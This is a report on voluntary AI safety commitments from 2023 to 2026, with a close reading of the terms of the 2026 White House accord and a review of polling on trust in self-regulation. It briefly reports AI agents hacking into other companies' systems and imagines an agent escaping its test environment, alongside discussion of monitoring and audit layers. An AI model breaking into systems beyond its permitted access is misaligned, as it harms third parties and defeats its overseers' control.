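# Voluntary commitments by AI developers: who trusts them, who signs them and when they matter

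## What is a voluntary commitment, and what have AI developers promised?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty if broken. Since 2023, AI developers have made a series of safety commitments. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, publish what the models can and cannot do and, in the extreme case, abandon a model whose risks they cannot reduce. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A company, government or group that signs a commitment is called a signatory.

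An outsider's ability to act on such a promise depends on verification and enforcement. Verification means that someone independent of the company checks whether it has kept the promise. Enforcement means that someone other than the company can penalise it if it has not. Companies practise self-regulation when they write, apply and check their own rules, alone or as an industry.

It can be unclear even who has made a promise. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts policy conferences, listed "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies among the contributors to a new set of principles in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), but it listed no signatures. On the same day, LaCasse called the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but added that it was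 unclear how binding the principles were.

### From a statement to a statute

Promises about AI safety range from a page on a company's website to a statute. The table shows who can check each form and who can punish a breach. It leaves out general laws against misleading customers or investors.

| Form | Example | Who can check | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own statement | A developer's published safety policy | The company; outsiders see only what it publishes | Nobody directly, though customers, staff and the press can make trouble |
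| A joint pledge to a government | The White House commitments of 2023 | The government and the public, again from what companies disclose | Nobody directly; the government can complain or propose a law |
| A code linked to a law | The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The regulator that applies the law | The regulator, under the law behind the code |
| A contract | A purchase agreement with safety terms | The other party, as far as the contract gives it access | The other party, in court |
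| A statute | A law obliging developers to publish and follow a safety policy | A regulator or court that can demand documents | The regulator or court |

A joint pledge adds less to a single company's statement than people might expect from the ceremony around it. It gives the government a common text for comparing companies, and no single company can quietly rewrite it. But the government gains no right to inspect anything, because only a law or a contract can give it that right.

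The same document can move along this range. Developers' safety policies began as statements each company made on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve of these policies, attributes part of their growing importance to their use in legislation. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

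### The main promises, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies would test their models by attacking them, and would share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they would protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and encourage outsiders to report flaws. For trust, they would mark AI-generated content, report on what new models can and cannot do, study societal harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, though this last commitment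 asked for little beyond their existing business.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

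Also in September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's own document describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had proposed the idea earlier that year. By the time METR recounted this in its review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were twelve such frameworks.

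At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned this practice of a few companies into a joint pledge. Sixteen companies agreed to it, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each company to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and says in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is sufficient, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

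That is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 list because it includes a condition for stopping, but it leaves most decisions to the company. The company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its risks and its adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy that paragraph by saying so.

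By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the list of signatories. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six with no published framework. Published frameworks keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the eighth successor to the original, with four of the new versions dated between February and May 2026. A company that revises its policy in this way changes a promise before it has to keep it, which is different from breaking a promise still in force. The Seoul text expressly allows revisions, so it is important to know which version a company had in force on a given day.

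AI companies made joint pledges again in the autumn of 2026. Six signed the White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). On 9 November, President Macron brought governments and companies together behind the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Under the call, developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, build in ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

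### The red-teaming promise, word by word

How much a commitment binds depends on its wording, so the first commitment of July 2023 is worth reading closely. It covers red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its faults before someone else does. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.

In the heading, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". In the paragraph below it, they commit only to "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts. They will give "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a model can do when it has tools or controls physical equipment; whether it can copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The commitment sets no minimum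 amount of testing, no passing grade and no deadline for establishing the regime.

The commitment also sets no consequence for a bad test result, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* soon after the announcement. A company could red-team a model, find that it gives real help to a bomb-maker, release it anyway, and still have kept this commitment. They also noted that the text didn't specify whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might change during further training.

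The text doesn't name anyone to whom the companies owe these commitments, and the government is not a party with rights under it. The public comes closest to being a recipient, because the companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures and, under the sixth commitment, to publish the results of adversarial tests of whether a model is fit to deploy.

The red-teaming regime covers "major public releases", so it excludes models that a company uses only in-house. The July 2023 commitments that mention particular models also applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. It isn't clear whether "current" means the frontier in July 2023, which would put many later models in scope, or the frontier at the time of each release, which would cover only models more powerful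 than any before them.

The White House fact sheet summarized the commitment more broadly, as security testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release", with no mention of a frontier. Someone who read only the fact sheet would have thought the companies had promised more than they had.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the clause for the eight new signatories to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose the best model on the market rates 100 on some scale of general ability, a company's own best rates 60, and it is about to release one that rates 75. The September wording covers that release, while the July wording would exempt it. The change was probably necessary because few of the September companies were about to overtake GPT-4, so the July wording would have applied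 only to models that most of them were not going to build. Both versions exempt a new model weaker than the company's best, however widely people use it. The Seoul text defines the models it covers more broadly than the July text, since it includes those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

The scope grew for these companies, but the duties loosened a little. The September signatories would red-team "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible enough for a company that sells image-editing software, but it also lets the company decide what is relevant. When the White House announced that Apple had signed, it did not specify which of the two texts Apple had accepted.

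In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The companies and the government therefore meant the promises as a stopgap. But nobody has the job of deciding which regulations would count, and it is unclear whether a state or foreign law would.

The third commitment, on model weights, is more concrete in places. Companies promise to limit access to people "whose job function requires it" and to run a programme to detect insider threats. The standard is the protection each company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, and outsiders cannot see that protection.

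### Why governments settled for promises, and what critics said

The main attraction of the pledges was speed, since companies could start at once while Congress was still holding hearings. *These tech giants are at the White House today* (Michigan Public, 2023) reported that the September signing came one day before a closed-door forum between AI executives and senators. *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023) quoted the White House on the president's wish to "move fast – very fast". Officials called the pledges a "bridge to government action", and the July text described them as only a first step towards binding obligations.

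Flexibility was another advantage of pledges over statutes. The 2023 text described red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a statute passed that summer might have fixed a poor testing method. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the Seoul commitments for allowing change as the technology developed. A pledge also needs no parliamentary majority and can cross borders, whereas neither Britain nor South Korea could have legislated for a developer in China.

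None of this settles how long voluntary commitments should stand in for regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul pledge in the same release but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry began its reply by saying that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

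Critics had raised the same worry in 2023. Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the White House commitments would lead to regulation or obstruct it, since a legislature has a reason to wait if companies are already promising to behave. Events over the next year offer some support for the more hopeful view. President Biden issued an executive order that, according to the White House, built on the commitments. But the actions reported under it were largely tasks for federal agencies, such as writing guidance and building test facilities, and guidance does not give anyone the power to punish a developer for breaking a promise.

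A column in the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, was harsher. Its writer called voluntary commitment by such large companies "more like a joke than anything serious", and argued that if regulators struggle to hold them to laws, promises will hardly do better. The writer predicted that companies would interpret the vague terms in their own favour whenever money was at stake, and use competition with China as the excuse. Weak law enforcement does not prove that promises will fail, because a company may fight a rule that others impose and yet keep a promise that suits it. But such a promise may change very little, and the writer also argued that these pledges create an illusion of safety while nothing changes in practice.

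### Three things to trust

People who argue about whether to trust AI companies are often talking about trust in different things. Some mean trust in a company's leaders, some in the promise those leaders have made, and others in the arrangement for checking whether they keep it.

Trust in the leaders is a belief about their honesty and motives. The columnist attacked it by pointing to the companies' past conduct, including Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Trust in the promise is a belief that keeping it would reduce the danger. A sincere chief executive can still sign a red-teaming commitment under which no test result ever blocks a release. Trust in the arrangement is a belief that someone would notice a breach and could act on it. People can have this trust even if they have a low opinion of those in charge. Airline passengers, for example, board without forming a view of the airline's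 directors, partly because inspectors check the aircraft.

A commitment can be worded too vaguely or checked too little, and safety frameworks have had both problems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that a reader could struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Under that study's scoring, a company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

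The wording of a commitment can improve well before there is any way to enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 the signatories of the White House accord agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and for board committees to review compliance. According to LaCasse, it was unknown what would happen to a company that missed those dates.

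## What did six companies promise at the White House in 2026, and how was it received?

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026, at a White House meeting about the risks of the most capable AI systems. Its title uses the term "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

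According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Some reports, including The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), list SpaceX instead of xAI. Musk heads both companies and the other five signatories are always the same, so both names refer to his one signature.

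Many executives attended without signing the accord, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had signed the 2023 commitments.

The meeting followed several weeks of public alarm. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* traces the alarm to a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic to air his fears about AI. In mid-September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow down until their safeguards caught up. He wanted the government to regulate every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency, outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI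 agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over one such attack, on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

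The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the summer's incidents. This monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it goes further than the 2023 red-teaming promise.

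In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose an agent in training escapes from its test environment and probes another firm's servers. The controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, and an auditor with no colleagues to protect should be able to spot the same failure. The board committee should then hear about it, even if the executives would rather it didn't. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already rely on such independent testing, on the principle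 that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work.

The weak point is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company chooses to inspect one agent session in a thousand for signs of hacking, an auditor can confirm that it does so and issue a clean report. The accord does not require anyone to assess whether one in a thousand is enough. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects to this freedom in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

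The accord also does not define its main terms. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance and privacy, noted that it provides no way to measure "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it does not set a common auditor or testing method for the six companies. The signatories are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings or sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

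### "Should" and "will"

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the pact introduces the four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement." He writes that any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show such a sentence to be false.

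A signatory could reach 2028 without an outside auditor and still sincerely believe that every company should have one. If the accord had instead said "each company will appoint an auditor by 31 March", a company without one on 1 April would have broken its word. Martin finds "will", the firmest verb in the accord, only towards the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

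The closing lines make the text somewhat stronger than this suggests. In them, the companies call the controls and audits critical whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Most readers would take that as a promise, and at least one signatory did. After the signing, Zuckerberg posted that the leaders of every major American lab had "committed to implementing robust internal controls", so it would be awkward for Meta to claim later that it had only offered an opinion about good practice. But the closing sentence sets no deadline, so a company that has done nothing can always say it is still working on the controls and audits.

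Some accounts replaced the accord's "should" with firmer words. The Western Journal wrote that each company "will" designate a board committee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the labs "must" implement internal controls and called their responsibilities "explicit and clear".

### The four CFIUS tests

By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin thinks the same tests are useful for judging the accord, and concludes that it leaves others to create conditions that would meet them.

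Martin doubts that the agreement will change what companies do, because it leaves their commercial incentives as they were. A developer has to divide limited money, staff and computing power between making its best model more capable and making its models more compliant and their reasoning easier to inspect. Martin argues that moving resources to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. He cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing that much money has a strong reason to get its next model to market.

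This argument is convincing about slowing down, which would be expensive, but less convincing about the hacking clause. Developers have their own reasons to install controls that keep their agents from breaking into other companies, since break-ins bring lawsuits and hostile headlines. The accord is most likely to be effective where it covers things the companies already want to do.

An agreement is verifiable only if someone other than the company can check whether the company has kept it. The external auditor could in principle do this, but it reports to the company's board and nothing has to be published, so outsiders would learn only what the company chose to tell them. They would also have no agreed definition of "robust" to judge that information against.

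The National Law Review notes that the accord puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance. The nearest thing to a monitor is the board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

The accord fails the test of enforceability because it contains no penalties. This is to be expected of a voluntary commitment, and it is a little unfair to judge one by the standards of a committee with legal powers. The failures on verification and monitoring are more significant because the companies could have avoided them without any new law. For example, they could have agreed to publish a summary of each audit or to adopt a shared definition of an adequate control.

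### The case for the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". There is some substance to "morally binding", because six executives gave their word in public, beside the president and their main competitors. A company that backs out will have to explain itself to all of them, though how much that matters depends on whether anyone finds out.

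The signatories made more modest claims. In his post, Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that the labs' technology will work as intended, and a starting point for industry-wide standards. That is a sensible defence of a one-page document, and it lets outsiders judge the accord by what the companies do next. His phrase "every major American lab" is more debatable, because Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

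There is also an argument for keeping the text loose. The National Law Review warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, and that developers may know things about their systems that regulators don't. Cato also values the flexibility, including labs' freedom to choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It expects audits to catch faults before they cause harm, and argues that if something does go wrong, the records would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. It also suggests that federal agencies could punish a company for breaking a public promise.

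An auditor who checks controls against the company's own intentions can't assure the public that labs are meeting "the highest standards of care", so Cato goes too far when it says the auditor's scrutiny would do this. The duties are also less clear than Cato says, since Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are "robust".

Its other reservations are mostly about companies outside the accord. A new frontier lab could simply ignore it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care and apply it to companies that never signed, but that would take time and litigation. Smaller firms also have no say in rules that may later apply to them.

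Cato also fears that an administration could use the accord's vagueness to punish labs with little justification. The accord does not specify what officials may do to a company that falls short, so they might seek fines or use export controls to shut it out of the market, as Cato says happened with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Most other critics fear that the accord leaves the companies too free. Both fears are reasonable, since the text does not settle who decides that a company has failed or what happens next.

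### The objections

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, reduced the accord to three lines: "We agree not to be regulated", "We agree not to give the public a voice" and "Trust us". The first line is unfair to the text, in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though they leave this for later. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, also notes that the accord does not support immediate legislation. Marcus's second line is harder to dispute, because users, employees and the general public have no role in any of the four layers.

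Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate, criticized the whole approach, writing, "Self-regulation isn't working." The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord could work if it were backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

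Marcus also noticed that the accord contains nothing about slowing down, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea about two weeks earlier. Amodei's essay asked for regulation, compulsory transparency and permanently embedded evaluators, but the accord he signed keeps the outside auditor without making anything compulsory. He may have thought it was the most he could get from that meeting, and signing it does not commit him to opposing a law.

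Even the promise to hold meetings raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government to waive those restrictions for safety work. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal antitrust officials won't act against the companies. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and according to Crowell & Moring, some had already filed antitrust suits by late October over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

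### The December meeting

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring lists four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

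On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The dates below come from the White House statement that CNA reported. The last column covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

| Step | Date | Evidence an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | A statement from the company |
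| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | A statement from the company |

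The dates partly address Martin's complaint about verbs. A company can visibly break a promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December", but it could not visibly break "we believe each company should". The exception is the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and misses that date will not have broken its promise.

The White House also described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than checking whether controls work as intended. If the companies write this broader job into their contracts, it would remove one of the accord's worst weaknesses. But the phrase may only be a loose summary of the original text.

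The other criticisms still apply. The minimum standards are "internal", so each company seems free to write its own. The dates therefore do little to answer Weatherall or Wheeler. The order is odd, because auditors are due a month before the standards. By the end of December the companies need only announce a process for introducing controls, so an auditor starting on 1 January might have little to audit. The reported terms also contain no duty to publish results.

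If the companies do meet the dates, it will also be hard to know how much the accord influenced them. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois has adopted a law on safety audits, that California created a process for validating AI auditors in October, and that Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements. A developer that expects to need an auditor anyway gives up little by promising to hire one.

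CNA's report of the meeting did not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Names would let outsiders look into an auditor's technical expertise, its other clients and how much of its income comes from the company it is checking.

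## Do people trust AI companies to police themselves, and do pledges change their minds?

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies, and when pollsters offer a choice, most prefer rules that the companies do not write. Pledges may still weaken demand for such rules. In experiments on environmental promises, even modest ones reduced support for strict regulation, though nobody appears to have run the same test on AI.

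### Trust in the people in charge

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. In response, 45% said none at all, 29% said not so much, 21% said some and 3% said a lot. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac published the results the day after the White House accord was signed, but the interviews had ended two days before the signing, so the answers can't be reactions to the accord.

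The question is about leaders and doesn't specify what people might trust them to do. Someone could think a chief executive is careless about jobs and electricity prices and still expect the company to test its models for cyberattacks. Such grievances are common. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 72% would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March.

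Like AI executives, big business and government are unpopular with Americans. In a Gallup (2026) poll from the first half of June, 20% of respondents chose one of the two most confident answers for large technology companies, compared with 17% for big business, 27% for the presidency and 9% for Congress. Some of the distrust that Quinnipiac found may therefore reflect a low opinion of powerful institutions in general, including those that would have to regulate AI.

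Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is more relevant to whether people would doubt a pledge, because it reports what they think of companies' motives. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and asked why AI companies propose regulations. About 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally.

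The remaining third said they were unsure or didn't know enough to say. Their views of the companies' motives aren't settled, so they have more room to change. The question was also about laws that companies propose for everyone. People might see a company's promise about its own conduct as more generous, or as a way to avoid the law altogether.

### Trust in the arrangement

Quinnipiac also asked whether the companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. 86% supported this and 9% opposed it. The question is about how companies should be controlled, whoever runs them. The support is more impressive because respondents were told about the possibility of slower development, but Quinnipiac didn't offer them a voluntary alternative.

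A June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, did offer a voluntary alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These majorities are large, but they are more than 20 points below Quinnipiac's 86%. Differences in samples and wording may explain part of the gap, but it probably also exists because some people who approve of compulsory standards would accept voluntary ones too.

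The same institute had commissioned a YouGov poll in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the results less than three weeks after the first seven companies made their commitments at the White House. Of the voters polled, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Yet only 56% wanted a federal agency to do it, while 14% were against and about 30% had no view. Many people evidently distrusted the executives but were not sure they wanted a government regulator instead.

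Later polls show the same hesitation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but they agreed little on who should regulate it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters in another poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view that had barely changed since 2023. People can doubt the government's ability and still want it to act. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety.

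Perhaps for this reason, people like the idea of a regulator who belongs to neither side. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to pick from a list the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, got 33%. AI companies got 21%, the same as an international organization such as one run by the United Nations, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

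Because each person had three picks, the 21% includes people who put AI companies third. The share who would choose companies as the only regulator can't be higher than that and is probably much lower. The question also didn't cover whether a particular promise was worth having. A person might leave companies off the list and still think it useful for them to promise outside audits.

The accord's external auditors may not be what people had in mind when they picked "independent experts" as a regulator. The auditors have no power to tell a company to stop, and those people may have wanted a body that did.

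### What people choose when they have to give something up

People tend to say yes to poll questions about safety because they give up nothing by agreeing. To avoid this problem, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with several features and researchers work out from thousands of choices how much each feature matters. The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

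Each person saw two invented proposals for regulating AI, side by side. The researchers randomly set whether each proposal aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether it came from government authorities or technology firms, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. For example, one pair might put a safety proposal from technology firms against an innovation proposal from the government, both national. Anyone who picked the safety proposal from that pair had to accept that technology firms wrote it.

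Each person made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and rated every proposal from 1 to 7. Before each set of three, they read a short text that described the benefits and risks at similar length. The researchers assigned features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from the government or to be international. If people picked safety proposals more often, safety itself must have been the reason.

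Each feature's score is the percentage of proposals with that feature that people chose, so a feature that made no difference would score 50%. Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. Government authorship beat company authorship by only about 3 points, roughly 51.5% to 48.5%.

These figures slightly understate how strongly people felt. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same kind of author, so that kind of author won once and lost once whichever proposal a person picked, which pulls the score towards 50%. A rough calculation that leaves those pairs out widens the 3-point gap to about 5 points. By that calculation, people chose a government proposal over a company one about 53 times in 100, and safety over innovation about 60 times in 100.

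That is a much smaller gap than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%, partly because the methods differ. A direct question about who should lead focuses attention on the companies' reputation, whereas someone comparing packages may decide based on their purpose and hardly consider who wrote them. The result is also an average across seven countries that differed widely, and the table shows which side people favoured in each.

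| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant difference, though leaning to safety | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant difference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant difference | International |
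| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more accepting of private authority where the state is less able to govern a complicated technology. This explanation fits Brazil and South Africa, but the study did not test it directly. Across the seven countries, people favoured government over firms for AI in policing and warfare, but showed no clear preference for AI in the workplace. The experiment did not cover the dangers that most frontier safety commitments address, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The results for policing and warfare are probably a better guide to views on those dangers than the workplace results, because mistakes there could also harm people who never dealt with the company.

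A more serious limitation is that the experiment described "the actors developing the proposed regulation", not voluntary commitments. People could reasonably assume that a regulation would bind companies whoever drafted it, so a preference for rules written by companies, as in Brazil, does not show a preference for promises without enforcement. The 53 in 100 might well have been higher if people had been choosing between a law and a pledge.

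Even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People preferred a government rule to a company one, but on average they leaned towards supporting the company's rule too. This is an early hint that a voluntary measure could satisfy some people who would prefer a law.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, people who trusted technology firms agreed about as much as those who didn't. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as did those who knew more about it. Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation or to whether people preferred government or company authorship.

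Trust in government did not matter in their data either. A year earlier, however, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reported that people who trusted the government were more likely to support both softer and stronger AI rules. The two studies measured support differently, and the link may exist only in some countries. If fear of the technology drives demand for regulation more than dislike of the companies does, a pledge might reduce that demand by making the technology seem a little safer, even if it didn't improve anyone's opinion of the executives.

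Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, is far from what people want, including in America. The evidence for this is strong on safety but much weaker on self-regulation, at least in the pooled results, where a small change in wording or in the mix of countries could affect the result. They also found that people with high education, high income and professional jobs had a stronger preference than others for governments to write the rules, so the wish to take rule-making away from companies is not simply popular anger at an elite.

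### Can a modest promise lower the demand for law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) that companies can forestall laws by adopting modest restraints of their own. Unlike lobbying, which targets politicians directly, a voluntary programme can influence the people who would otherwise press politicians to act.

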